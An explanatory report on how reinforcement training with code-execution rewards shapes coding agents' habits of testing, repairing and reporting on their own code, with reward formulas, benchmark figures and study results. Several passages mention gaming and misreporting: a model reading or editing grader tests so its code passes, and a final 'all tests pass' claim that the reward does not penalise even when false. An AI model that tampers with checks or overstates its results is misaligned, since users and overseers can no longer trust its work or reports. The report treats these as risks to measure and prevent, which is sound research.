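# How reinforcement training on code execution feedback affects coding models' testing and verification

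## Background: training coding models by running their code

Reinforcement learning from code execution trains language models to program. The model writes or changes code, a computer runs it against tests, and the result determines whether training makes the model's actions more or less likely. Programming suits this method because a computer can check whether code passes its tests without a human having to read it.

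Execution feedback consists of the error messages, printed output, and test results that code produces when it runs. Developers can convert this feedback into a score for training the model, and the model can read it during a task to correct its own work. Current training does both at once, which makes it hard to tell what a model has learned when its score improves. The model may have improved at either of two different abilities, or both: repairing code after a failure, and choosing to check code that has not yet been shown to be wrong.

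### One small bug

Suppose a website shows search results ten to a page. A function calculates the number of pages by dividing the number of results by ten and dropping the remainder. For 20 results it correctly returns 2. For 25 it also returns 2, so the site doesn't show the last five results. A user complains, and a programmer gives the complaint to a coding model.

The model opens the file and adds one to the answer, so that 25 results give 3 pages. Then it runs the project's existing tests, and one fails because 20 results give 3 pages instead of 2. After reading the test output, the model changes the code to round up instead, because adding one is wrong whenever the division leaves no remainder. It runs the tests again, and now 20 results give 2 pages and 25 give 3.

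In the run-fail-repair loop, the model only produces text. A program around it, the harness, gives it tools, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. *Repair* here means using that feedback to turn code that failed a run into code that works.

Real sessions are longer but follow the same pattern. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent writing a script to wait for a database to start. The agent writes its own small parser for the database address. Before finishing, it tests an address that includes a port number, and the session's first failure appears when the database program reports that no database called "db:5432" exists. The parser had mistaken the host and port for the database's name. The agent replaces its parser with an existing library and checks the script again.

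### From a finished attempt to a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it acts as a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) gives examples of actions for a model fixing bugs, such as rerunning the tests, trying another patch or narrowing down the location of the fault. A rollout, which some papers call a trajectory, is one complete attempt at a task, including every action and its result. When the rollout ends, the model's final code is run through a grader, a set of tests or checks that is normally hidden from the model. The grader's result becomes the reward.

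Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, use a very simple reward rule. A rollout earns 1 if its final code passes the grader's tests and 0 otherwise, minus a penalty if it runs past a set number of steps. They sample ten rollouts per task, and training favours the actions in rollouts that scored above the group's average. This is an outcome reward, which means it depends on the final code and no individual step earns anything. In the page-count example, a rollout that adds one, runs the tests, catches the mistake and repairs it would earn 1, and so would a rollout that rounds up on the first try and submits without running anything.

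The model must not be able to read or edit the tests that grade its code. If it could read them, it could write code that handles only the tested cases, and if it could edit them, it could change them so that its code passes. *LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents, therefore withholds the tests until grading and undoes any edits the agent has made to test files.

When the task is a change to a repository (a project's whole body of code), the grader usually combines two kinds of test, described in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the requested change has been made correctly. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the change and must still pass after it, which checks that existing behaviour still works. For the page counter, "25 results give 3 pages" is a fail-to-pass test and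 "20 results give 2" is a pass-to-pass test. Adding one to the answer passes the first test but fails the second, so the submission fails, because every test has to pass.

Current agents seldom break existing behaviour. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests fifteen agents on bugs in interactive software. The agents kept existing behaviour intact in at least 97.5% of tasks, but the best one solved only 59.0%. In nearly all the failures, the agent had not fixed the bug it was asked to find.

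### Three benchmarks

Most of the measurements in this field come from a few public collections of tasks.

SWE-bench Verified gives the model the text of a real GitHub issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The model must write a code change that passes both kinds of test. The original SWE-bench drew its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For the Verified version, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified in February 2026. It had audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, often tests that reject correct code. Every leading model it examined could also reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some tasks.

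*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) requires bigger changes. It contains 1,865 problems from 41 repositories, with reference solutions that average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. The model gets a rewritten problem statement, a list of requirements and, where the tests depend on them, the names of the classes and functions to create. It works in the repository as it was before the original change, without the new tests that came with that change. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because it estimated, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests that fail correct code, and others have tests that check too little and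 pass incomplete fixes. These flaws matter for any study of how well models check their own work, because when a grader wrongly rejects good code, a sound check by the model looks mistaken.

Terminal-Bench covers command-line work more broadly, such as compiling code, training a model or configuring a system. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task consists of a written instruction, a container (an isolated machine image) to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has run the grader in a separate container from the agent, which prevents many ways of cheating. Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding* leaderboard lists 66 tasks in version 4.0, from August 2026, and each task now has an eight-hour time limit. Luo and colleagues used the older version 2.1, which has 89 tasks and is close to saturated. Vals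 AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) gives a top score of 87.64% as of October 2026.

### From test scores to agents

The work from before 2025 is history by now, but it explains why "training on execution feedback" can mean such different things. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, had a model write a whole program in one go for a competition-style problem. They ran the program against unit tests (small tests of single pieces of behaviour) and gave it one of four scores:

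| Result of the run | Score |
|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1.0 |
| It crashes when the tests run | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails at least one test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1.0 |

Training then compared this score with that of a baseline program, which the model produced by always choosing the most likely next token. A flawed program could still earn credit if it was less flawed than the baseline. The model that wrote the programs did not read error messages during this training. When generating solutions afterwards, the researchers passed failed programs and their error types to a separate repair model, which had learned by imitating correct programs rather than from a reward.

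Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, got more out of the same test runs. Their model kept generating fresh programs throughout training, where CodeRL had learned from samples collected beforehand. If an error message pointed to a particular line, the penalty applied to that line alone. And a program that failed only some of its tests received partial credit:

reward = −0.3 + 1.3 × (tests passed ÷ tests run)

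A program that passed half its tests earned 0.35. But all this detail still went into the score. The model received a penalty on the faulty line but not the message that identified it as faulty.

Later work also showed the model the error text. In *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the harness ran the tests automatically and returned the results, and the model revised its program after each failed run. In 2025, Golubev and colleagues trained an agent that runs code only by issuing its own shell commands. It also edits files and ends the rollout with a submit command. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that their model solved in one attempt rose from 11% to 39%, with roughly the first nine points coming from a preliminary stage in which the model imitated its own successful attempts. Current systems keep this arrangement. *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, trains agents on rewards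 from running synthesized tests, without a learned judge.

### Four behaviours

Once a model chooses its own commands, "good at testing" can mean at least four things.

A model can use execution feedback that it is given, as when it receives the message "expected 2, got 3" and has to find the right edit. It can also choose to seek feedback, as when no message has arrived and the code looks finished, but the model uses an action to run it anyway. A *self-check* is any run that the model chooses to make to judge its own work, whether it runs existing tests or new ones.

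Verification can also mean writing a test that can expose an error. If the model has added one to the page count, a check with 25 results passes and misses the bug, while a check with 20 would catch it. A *false acceptance* is a self-check that passes code the grader rejects. Finally, verification can mean reporting truthfully. In its closing statement, or *completion claim*, the model may admit that it tried a single input or declare that everything works.

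Luo and colleagues measured several of these separately in ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1. They used language models as judges to find the point in each session where the agent first had a complete solution, rebuilt that state in a fresh environment, and ran the official grader on it. This let them compare the result of the agent's own check with whether the solution was correct. The agents began a check in 99.53% of cases, but they caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.36% of those they caught. Across the ten agents, the rate of starting a check varied by less than two percentage points, while the rate of successful repair ranged from 23.65% to 75.68%.

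All ten worked in the same harness, which may partly explain why checking was so uniform. In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), where agents built small TypeScript programs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the finished demo in every trial, GPT-5 in 53% of them and Gemini Flash in none. Whether a model checks at all can therefore vary widely with the model and the setting.

Older evidence suggests that writing a test that exposes a bug is a separate skill from fixing it. In *SWT-Bench* (2024), an agent built on GPT-4 wrote a test that reproduced the problem for 44 GitHub issues and produced a working fix for 50 from the same set. Only 7 issues were in both groups, and there was no statistical evidence of a link. GPT-4 is long out of date, and a stronger model would presumably have more overlap simply because it succeeds more often. Researchers still separate the two skills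 when training current models, though. *ExecCritic* (2026) uses one agent to write tests and another to make repairs, each with its own reward function.

An agent's reporting also needs to be measured separately from its testing. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) records separately whether an agent runs tests, writes a test, ends on a passing run and claims success. It counts a success claim if one of the agent's last three messages makes one and the final message contains no hedge, so a model that usually finishes without closing text will hardly ever register a claim, true or false. Harness developers also distinguish testing from reporting. According to *PhysCodeGym* (2026), the instructions in recent versions of Anthropic's Claude Code stress honest reporting of failed tests and skipped steps, but lack the broad push towards testing found in OpenAI's Codex instructions.

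These comparisons are between different models, not one model before and after training, so they cannot show how training changes each behaviour. There is reason to expect uneven effects, though, because training can strengthen only behaviours that occur in the rollouts and affect the reward. If the harness runs the tests automatically, the model practises repairing code but not deciding to run something. If the model runs its own commands, it practises both, but the reward is still 1 or 0 depending on whether the final code is correct, regardless of how carefully the model tested it. A grader that only runs the code also ignores the closing message, so a false "all tests pass" does not lower the reward. Practising repair is still likely to improve checking somewhat, since an agent cannot repair an error it has not found.

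## How a reward for working code reaches the decision to test

Training on an outcome reward can make a model test more, even though the model isn't directly rewarded for testing, because training reinforces everything the model did in a successful rollout, including running tests. If rollouts with a self-check pass the grader more often than rollouts without one, training strengthens the habit of checking more often than it weakens it.

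### From one score to every action

Most current recipes judge a rollout against others on the same task, often eight in all. A short formula turns their rewards into group-relative advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean) ÷ std

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, and mean and std are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in that rollout, and a negative one makes it less likely. The best-known method of this kind is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization).

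The whole rollout receives this one number. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two models trained partly on software tasks, describes the final verdict as "propagated to every token of the trajectory through the advantage". In practice, that means every token the model wrote, which covers its reasoning, edits and commands but not the text that tools sent back, such as test output. So when the model runs the tests in a rollout that gets a positive advantage, it becomes slightly more likely to write a test command in a similar situation.

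To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model makes eight attempts at the page-count bug. Four run a self-check before submitting, and three of those pass the grader. The other four submit without checking, and one passes. The rewards are four 1s and four 0s, so their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each passing attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1, and each failing one gets −1. The checking attempts average (1 + 1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = +0.5 and the unchecked ones average −0.5, so on balance training pushes the model towards checking.

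The signal is noisy, though. One checked rollout failed, and training discourages its test command as strongly as it encourages those in the three checked rollouts that passed. The unchecked rollout that passed by luck gets +1, which encourages submitting without testing. Everything else in a rollout, such as the files it opened or the order of its edits, receives the same number. The preference for checking shows up only in the average over many groups.

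The reward also reinforces behavior that accompanies success, whether or not it causes that success. Comparing attempts at the same task controls for difficulty, because a hard task lowers the scores of all eight rollouts. But a model might check its work mostly when an attempt is going smoothly and it has turns to spare, and training would then reinforce checking for successes it didn't cause. A model that checks mostly when an attempt is already going badly would instead learn to check less.

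If two of the four checked rollouts and two of the four unchecked ones passed instead, both halves would average 0, and training would not consistently favour either. In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) trained small models on system-administration and customer-service tasks designed so that following certain rules, such as verifying a precondition before acting, made no difference to whether the task succeeded. With only an outcome reward, the agents learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. When Li and Shi added a separate penalty for breaking the rules, a credit for following them and a few demonstrations, violations fell to near zero and success stayed high.

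The example generalises. If a share s of the rollouts run a check, and p_c and p_u are the pass rates with and without one, the group's mean reward is s × p_c + (1 − s) × p_u. Subtracting that from p_c gives the average advantage of the checking rollouts:

(1 − s) × (p_c − p_u) ÷ std

Because of the first factor, the expression is zero when every rollout in the group runs a check (s is 1), however useful the checks were, since there is no unchecked attempt to compare them with. If no rollout runs a check, there is no checking to reinforce. For agents that almost always check, like those Luo and colleagues studied, an outcome reward can therefore do little to change the decision to check. It can do more to change which check the agent runs and how it uses the result.

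The gap p_c − p_u depends on how often the code is wrong, how often the check catches the error, and how often the model then repairs it. Luo and colleagues' agents caught and repaired roughly 30% of their wrong solutions. At that rate, a check adds about 15 percentage points to the pass rate if half of the first solutions are wrong, but only 3 points if a tenth are. These figures ignore cases where a check wrongly rejects good code and leads the model to break it. A model therefore gains less from checking as its first solutions improve.

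### Groups that carry no signal

If all eight rollouts solve the task, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. The same happens when all eight fail. For a task that the model solves with probability q, the chance that a group of G rollouts ends in one of these two ways is

q^G + (1 − q)^G

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) calculate in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* that with eight rollouts this chance is 43% at q = 0.1 and 66% at q = 0.05. The formula is symmetric, so a task that the model solves nine times in ten also wastes 43% of its groups. At q = 0.5 the figure is under 1%. Increasing the group size to 32 rollouts lowers the chance at q = 0.1 to about 3%.

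Groups without signal are common in real training runs. In *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (Tang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a 9-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. All eight failed in 50.9% of groups and all eight passed in 7.8%, which left 41.4% with a mix of passes and failures. The problem can get worse as a model improves. *LEGO-RL* reports that the share of groups without signal rose from 44.7% to 51.4% between the first and last pass through the tasks in one harness, because the number of groups where every attempt passed grew by more than the number where every attempt failed shrank.

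*LEGO-RL* screened its candidate tasks by having a model attempt each one four times. The model failed all four attempts on 72.7% of the tasks and succeeded in all four on 13.4%. *LEGO-RL* kept only tasks that the model solved one to three times. A model trained on these selected tasks improved, while one trained on an equally large pool of unscreened tasks finished at its starting level.

A model therefore learns whether to test almost entirely from tasks it sometimes solves. On a very hard task, it may find and fix three real bugs by checking its code, but if a fourth remains, the rollout scores 0 like the rest of its group. On an easy task, a pointless check doesn't lower the score unless the reward penalizes checking.

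### Partial credit that regressions cancel

One way to get a signal out of hard tasks is to give credit for part of the work, as RLTF did. For agents that edit existing software, rewarding the plain fraction of tests passed creates a bad trade, since a model could gain new features by breaking old ones. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen block that trade with a gate:

reward = (share of requested checks passed) if every pass-to-pass test still passes, and 0 otherwise

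A rollout that satisfies 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25. One that satisfies all 12 but breaks one existing behaviour scores 0, even if 99 other pass-to-pass tests still succeed. The command-line tasks have no pass-to-pass tests, so their reward is the share of checks passed.

The gate could encourage self-checks even when no rollout solves the task. In another invented example, eight rollouts all fall short of a complete solution. Four of them run the project's existing tests, keep them passing, and satisfy 6 of the 12 new checks. The other four skip the existing tests and satisfy 9 of 12, but break something. With an all-or-nothing reward, every rollout scores 0 and the group provides no learning signal. With the gated reward, the first four score 0.5 and the others 0, so their advantages are +1 and −1, and training reinforces running the existing tests.

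Mehta and colleagues make a similar argument about tests that the model writes itself. Their agents never see the tests of the requested behaviour, so an agent has to decide what to check, and its own tests of the stated requirements are its best evidence about its score. Rollouts with better tests catch more errors and score higher, and in their words "the advantage credits the testing along with the fix". This argument is consistent with the formula, but they trained one model once, with both the gate and partial credit in place, so their improved benchmark scores cannot show how much either contributed.

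A more direct method pays for the act of testing. Li and Shi analyse a reward of the form R = O + β × Φ, where O is the outcome, Φ scores something the agent did along the way, and β sets its weight. The variance of the reward within a group is then

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² × Var(Φ) + 2β × Cov(O, Φ)

If all the rollouts fail, or all succeed, O is the same for each of them and only the middle term remains. In one of their illustrations, four attempts at a bug fix all fail, and a small bonus for running tests separates the attempts that ran them from those that didn't. The model can then learn from a group that would otherwise have provided no training signal. But because the bonus is the only signal in such a group, the model learns to run tests whether or not they find anything.

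### When checking has a price

A self-check takes tokens, turns and time, and many developers penalize their use in the reward because users dislike slow, expensive agents. The effect of a small penalty depends on whether the advantage formula divides by the standard deviation.

Suppose that, on the task that all eight rollouts solve, the four that checked each lose 0.1 from their reward. The rewards are then four 0.9s and four 1.0s, with a mean of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each checking rollout gets an advantage of (0.9 − 0.95) ÷ 0.05 = −1. Each rollout that skipped the check gets +1, the same as for solving the task in the first example. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the checking rollouts' advantage would be only −0.05. The table gives the average advantage of the four checking rollouts in several such illustrations.

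| Outcome in the group of eight | Cost of a check | Divided by std | Not divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 4 checked and 1 of 4 unchecked pass | 0 | +0.5 | +0.25 |
| 3 of 4 checked and 1 of 4 unchecked pass | 0.1 | +0.42 | +0.20 |
| 2 of 4 checked and 2 of 4 unchecked pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight pass | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight pass | 0.1 | −1 | −0.05 |
| All eight fail | 0.1 | −1 | −0.05 |

Making the penalty smaller doesn't help, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion. With a penalty of 0.001, the standardised advantage is still −1. *TAP* (2026), a paper on training agents to act safely, explains that the squares of the standardised advantages in a group always add up to the number of rollouts, as long as the rewards differ at all. A group whose rewards differ only by a trivial penalty therefore carries as much total weight as one in which half the rollouts failed. A single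 penalised rollout in a group of G gets −√(G − 1) whatever the size of the penalty, which is about −2.6 in a group of eight. If seven rollouts check and one skips, the one that skips gets about +2.6, which can start to erode a nearly universal habit of checking.

Dividing by the standard deviation can reverse the direction of learning. If half of the groups look like the table's second row and half like its fifth, and the model cannot distinguish the two kinds of task in advance, the average push on checking is about −0.29 with the division. The model then learns to check less, even though checking triples the pass rate on the harder tasks. Without the division, the average push is about +0.08, and the model learns to check more.

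Developers of production systems have run into this. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the company leaves out the division because otherwise "small behavioral differences get massively upweighted" in groups where every rollout is equally correct. *CodeMidas* switches it off too. Cursor does charge for effort, with a penalty that rises quickly at first and then flattens:

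C(x) = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) ÷ (k(1 − q))

k and q set the shape of the curve (this q is not the solve probability used earlier), and x is a weighted sum of the rollout's tokens, tool calls and turns. A self-check increases all three. The penalty for each extra unit of effort is (1 + kx)^(−q), which falls as the rollout gets longer. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit adds 0.83 and the hundred-and-first about 0.10. A test run after a one-line fix therefore adds a much larger penalty than the same test run late in a long session. Cursor wants the model to be quick on easy requests and to take its time on hard ones.

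The bottom row of the table, where every attempt fails, is the more worrying one. A flat penalty is then the only thing that distinguishes the rollouts, so the model learns to stop checking on the tasks where its code is wrong. Li and Shi call the extreme case an inaction trap. In their experiments, training on a penalty alone drove task success to zero in every run, because the easiest way to avoid a penalty is to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026), which covers tool use more generally, warns that strong tool penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools before it has learned when they help.

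Multiplying the reward by a discount for each check does not penalize failed attempts, because their reward is already zero. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a reward of this kind, in which every unit test and every trial run of the code shrinks the final reward. In the simplest version of the problem, the best rule is to commit to an answer once the probability that it is right exceeds the discount factor. If a check reduces the reward by a tenth, the agent should check whenever it is less than 90% sure. In a small coding task, agents had to load a data file of unknown format and could either test their assumptions or just run their code. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did not learn the best policy, but they did better when they were also given estimated probabilities for each format. This suggests that models learn an average rate of checking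 more readily than they learn when a check is worthwhile.

Another option is to penalize checks only after the model has shown that it can manage without them. *Translate-R1* (2026) does this for a translation tool, applying the penalty only when at least a set number of attempts without the tool were correct. Applied to self-checks with a threshold of three, this rule would add no penalty in the first example, where one unchecked rollout passed by luck, but would penalize checks in the all-solved group. The paper also tests a looser rule that applies the penalty if any attempt without the tool succeeds, so one lucky guess would trigger it.

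### Limits, errors and other hidden prices

Training can discourage checking even without an explicit length penalty, because every agent has a maximum number of turns or tokens and a test run uses some of them. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a reward of 0 for any rollout that hits its step limit, so a check that uses up the last turns can turn a success into a failure. Mehta and colleagues exclude rollouts cut off by a length limit from training. This removes the punishment, but such a rollout isn't reinforced either, however careful it was.

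Penalties for errors may also affect the decision to test. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a penalty of 0.05 on the tokens of any step whose tool call led to an execution error. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (Ruan, Lin et al., 2026) uses a similar penalty and another for long responses within a single turn. The length penalty should do little to discourage testing, because test commands are short. An error penalty could discourage it more if failed tests count as execution errors, because it would then penalize the checks that found a bug. Ruan and colleagues report only how often their agents solved the training tasks, so the effect on testing is unknown. The *Laguna* recipe also subtracts 0.1 when an agent stops before a minimum number of tool calls. This could encourage testing, although an agent can reach the minimum without testing anything.

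Some versions of the training loss average over the tokens of each rollout separately. A rollout with a self-check is usually longer, so each of its tokens counts for less. If a checked rollout has 20,000 tokens, an unchecked one has 10,000, and both pass, each action in the checked rollout gets half as much reinforcement. Cursor removed this kind of length adjustment because it biases training.

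### What happened to testing in practice

In the most direct measurement of testing under such pressures, Tang and colleagues found that testing fell during training, contrary to the simple expectation that rewarding correct code will increase it. Their agent ran tests an average of 2.87 times per rollout in the first ten updates of the first pass through the tasks, and 1.58 times in the first ten updates of the second pass, a drop of 45%. Over the whole run, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 42.2% to 47.8%. Testing declined almost as much in a variant that gave the agent written advice on repair strategies, and it fell by 57% in another variant, even though that one's harness included a testing tool and reminders to use it.

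Tang and colleagues do not claim to know what caused the drop. It cannot be division by the standard deviation, because they did not use it, and their reward was either 1 or 0. One possible cause is the turn limit, since rollouts averaged 52 turns out of a permitted 60 and many agents must have been close to running out. Another is familiarity, since the second pass repeated the same 1,058 tasks and the model may have needed fewer tests to get them right. They trained each variant only once, so the size of the drop could differ in another run.

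Models that reason in text without running code have shown a different pattern. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) rewarded such models for shorter answers and used another language model to classify their reasoning steps. Backtracking became less common during training, while the share of verification steps stayed about the same. But checking a line of reasoning takes only a few more sentences, while checking a program takes a command, a turn and the time to run it. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out a limit on how gentle length penalties can be. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, some longer-than-average correct answers will inevitably get negative advantages.

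### When the harness does the testing

Tang and colleagues' system included a second model that redesigned the agent's tools during training. In response to the decline, this model changed the tool that prepares the final code change so that it ran related tests automatically and the harness reported any failures. In a trial, the new version raised the pass rate by 6.3% relative to the previous tools.

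Automatic testing cannot teach a model to choose to test, though it is a sensible way to get better code. The model doesn't write the test command, so training can't reinforce those tokens. Every rollout also includes the test run, so s equals 1 and there is no untested work to compare against. The model practises repair instead, as in RLEF. It could also lose the habit of checking its work, because its own checks stop affecting the outcome once the harness catches the same errors.

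A comparison by Tang and colleagues fits this account. Their agent, trained with redesigned tools, solved 57.6% of SWE-bench Verified with those tools and 52.8% with only the basic ones. A model trained with only the basic tools solved 52.2%. Most of the benefit therefore depended on the redesigned harness. But the redesign included eight tools and five automatic messages, so automatic testing accounts for an unknown part of the difference.

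### When checking should grow, stay flat or shrink

If each rollout that includes checking receives a fixed penalty c, the average update toward checking within a group has the same sign as p_c − p_u − c, where p_c and p_u are the pass rates with and without checking. Checking should therefore become more frequent when it raises the pass rate by more than c, provided the model sometimes checks and sometimes doesn't on tasks it solves only part of the time. Partial credit extends this to harder tasks, because a check can then raise the reward before the model can solve the whole task. Hidden tests also help, because the agent cannot simply run the grader.

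A model's rate of testing should stay roughly flat when training can't compare rollouts that include a check with rollouts that don't, either because the harness runs the tests or because every rollout already includes a check. It should also stay roughly flat when checks never lead to a successful repair, as long as running them doesn't lower the reward. In these cases, the reward doesn't consistently push the rate in either direction, though chance successes can still move it up or down over a short run.

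Training should make a model check its code less when the penalties for checking outweigh the benefit. Dividing by the standard deviation of rewards within a group of attempts makes this much more likely, because it magnifies small penalties when all the attempts pass or all fail. Tight turn limits can have a similar effect.

The incentive to test can also change during a single training run. Early on, a weak model fails most tasks outright, so it gets little signal about whether checking helps. As it begins to solve some tasks, a check that leads to a repair can decide whether it succeeds, and the habit of checking should strengthen. Later, when most first attempts are correct, the benefit of checking falls towards zero, but a test run takes as much compute as before. A model trained for long enough on a fixed set of tasks could therefore learn to test its code and later stop doing so.

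## Repairing code after a failed run

Training a model on the run-fail-repair loop makes it better at repair, at least on short programming problems. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the harness runs the tests after every attempt, so the results don't depend on whether the model chooses to check its code. Even in these experiments, some of the improvement, and sometimes most of it, comes from the model writing better code without any feedback.

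### Repair against starting again

A model that gets an error message also gets another attempt, and another attempt helps even without the message. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time, and the tests can identify a correct program, three independent attempts solve it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Three attempts with feedback therefore have to succeed more than 49% of the time to show that the feedback helped.

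Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing failed programs with writing new ones, using Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The model wrote several initial programs, and for each one that failed it saw the error message, explained the bug and wrote a repair. The baseline was the pass rate of an equal total number of programs written from scratch. With GPT-4 on APPS, a collection of interview and contest problems, ten initial programs with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 fresh programs. Two initial programs with ten repairs each had 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 fresh ones. So for a fixed number of programs, writing more varied initial programs worked better than repairing the same ones repeatedly.

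The weak step seems to have been diagnosing why the code failed. When human programmers explained the failures instead of GPT-4, the share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% to 52.6%. Explanations from a stronger model also helped weaker models.

A year later, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) tested three published debugging systems in *AI Agents That Matter*, using HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python functions. Their simplest baseline called GPT-4 again, up to five times, whenever the code failed the example tests, with slightly more randomness on each call. The best debugging system was not significantly more accurate than this baseline, and the three systems cost from 50% more to over 50 times more. They left open whether debugging would be worthwhile on harder tasks such as SWE-bench.

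Neither paper trained a model to use feedback, so repair may be a skill that models had not yet learned.

### The RLEF experiment

Gehring and colleagues tested that possibility with reinforcement learning from execution feedback (RLEF). They used CodeContests, a collection of difficult competitive programming problems. Each problem has a few public tests (usually one in the problems used for evaluation) and a larger set of private tests.

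The model writes a Python program and the harness runs it on the public tests. If a test fails, the harness returns the input with the expected and actual outputs, or a crash report, or a note that the program ran out of time or memory, and asks for another program. The rollout ends when the public tests pass or after three attempts. The reward then depends on both sets of tests:

| Event | Reward |
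|---|---|
| The final program passes every public and private test | 1 |
| The final program fails any test | −1 |
| A response contains no valid code | −0.2 |

The private tests stop a model from earning the reward by copying expected outputs from the feedback. A further penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its original behaviour.

They trained with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method than GRPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward from the conversation so far, rather than comparing rollouts within a group. The advantage of a response is the reward that followed it minus the prediction. Suppose the network predicts −0.5 at the start of a rollout, the first program fails and the second passes everything. The reward that followed the first program is 1, so its advantage is 1 − (−0.5) = 1.5, even though the program was wrong. The second program's advantage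 depends on a new prediction, based on a conversation that now includes the failure.

The table shows the percentage of CodeContests test problems that Meta's Llama 3.1 models solved with up to three attempts, after different kinds of training.

| Training | 8B model | 70B model |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 10.5 | 27.5 |
| Imitating successful rollouts | 10.0 | 27.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 10.9 | 32.9 |
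| The same, plus a separate repair model | 12.6 | not tested |
| Reinforcement learning on three attempts without feedback | 10.9 | not tested |
| RLEF | 16.0 | 40.1 |

Gehring and colleagues collected more than 300,000 successful rollouts for imitation training, but it did not improve either model. Reinforcement learning on single attempts improved the 70B model by 5.4 points, and adding the repair loop improved it by another 7.2. Almost all of the 8B model's gain came from the loop.

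Two of the rows are weaker comparisons than they look. The separate repair model was trained on pairs of a failed program and a randomly chosen correct program for the same problem, so it was learning to replace programs more than to repair them. In the run without feedback, the model had to submit three programs even if its first passed the public tests. It could therefore turn a correct program into a wrong one, which a model trained with RLEF had less chance to do. The missing feedback is probably not the only reason for that run's low score.

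Earlier models failed to solve more problems by repairing code than by making separate attempts with the same amount of compute. The next table makes this comparison for RLEF, giving solve rates before and after training for three separate attempts and for three successive attempts with feedback. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ contain easier problems that the models had not trained on.

| Benchmark and model | Separate, before | With feedback, before | Separate, after | With feedback, after |
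|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests, 8B | 11.8 | 10.5 | 9.7 | 16.0 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 26.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 | 40.1 |
| HumanEval+, 8B | 65.3 | 63.9 | 67.5 | 69.5 |
| HumanEval+, 70B | 73.2 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| MBPP+, 8B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 57.0 | 63.1 |
| MBPP+, 70B | 66.9 | 70.2 | 67.6 | 72.2 |

Before training, feedback lowered the 8B model's CodeContests score by 1.3 points and raised the 70B model's by 1.2, much as the earlier papers would suggest. After training, it raised their scores by 6.3 and 9.8 points. This is the best single piece of evidence that training teaches models to repair code. The effect is weaker on problems less like the training ones. On HumanEval+, feedback raised the 70B model's score by 1.8 points both before and after training, so its improvement there came entirely from better first attempts.

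The gain from RLEF also shrinks when the model gets more attempts. When the 70B model could write 100 programs per problem and submit ten, RLEF raised its score from 50.3 to 54.5, a third of the improvement it made with three attempts. Many of the problems that training let the model solve within three attempts must already have been solvable with more attempts.

### Targeted repair or varied guessing

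A trained model could do better on later attempts without using the feedback. The untrained Llama models often submitted the same program again after a failure, even when shown the error. Learning to submit something different would alone have raised their scores, and the trained models did make larger edits between attempts.

To tell the two explanations apart, Gehring and colleagues gave the trained models random feedback, taken from running a wrong solution to a different problem. The rollout still ended if the model's own program passed its public tests, so another turn indicated that the last program had failed, but the details of the feedback were useless. A model that only guesses would do equally well with real and random feedback.

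The trained models' pass@1 was lower with random feedback than with real feedback, and the gap widened as the number of allowed attempts grew. Pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten rollouts succeeds, was only slightly lower. With ten rollouts, varied guessing finds most of the answers that targeted repair would have found, but within a single rollout the model needs the real error to find them reliably. Training had taught the models both to vary their programs and to use feedback to target the changes.

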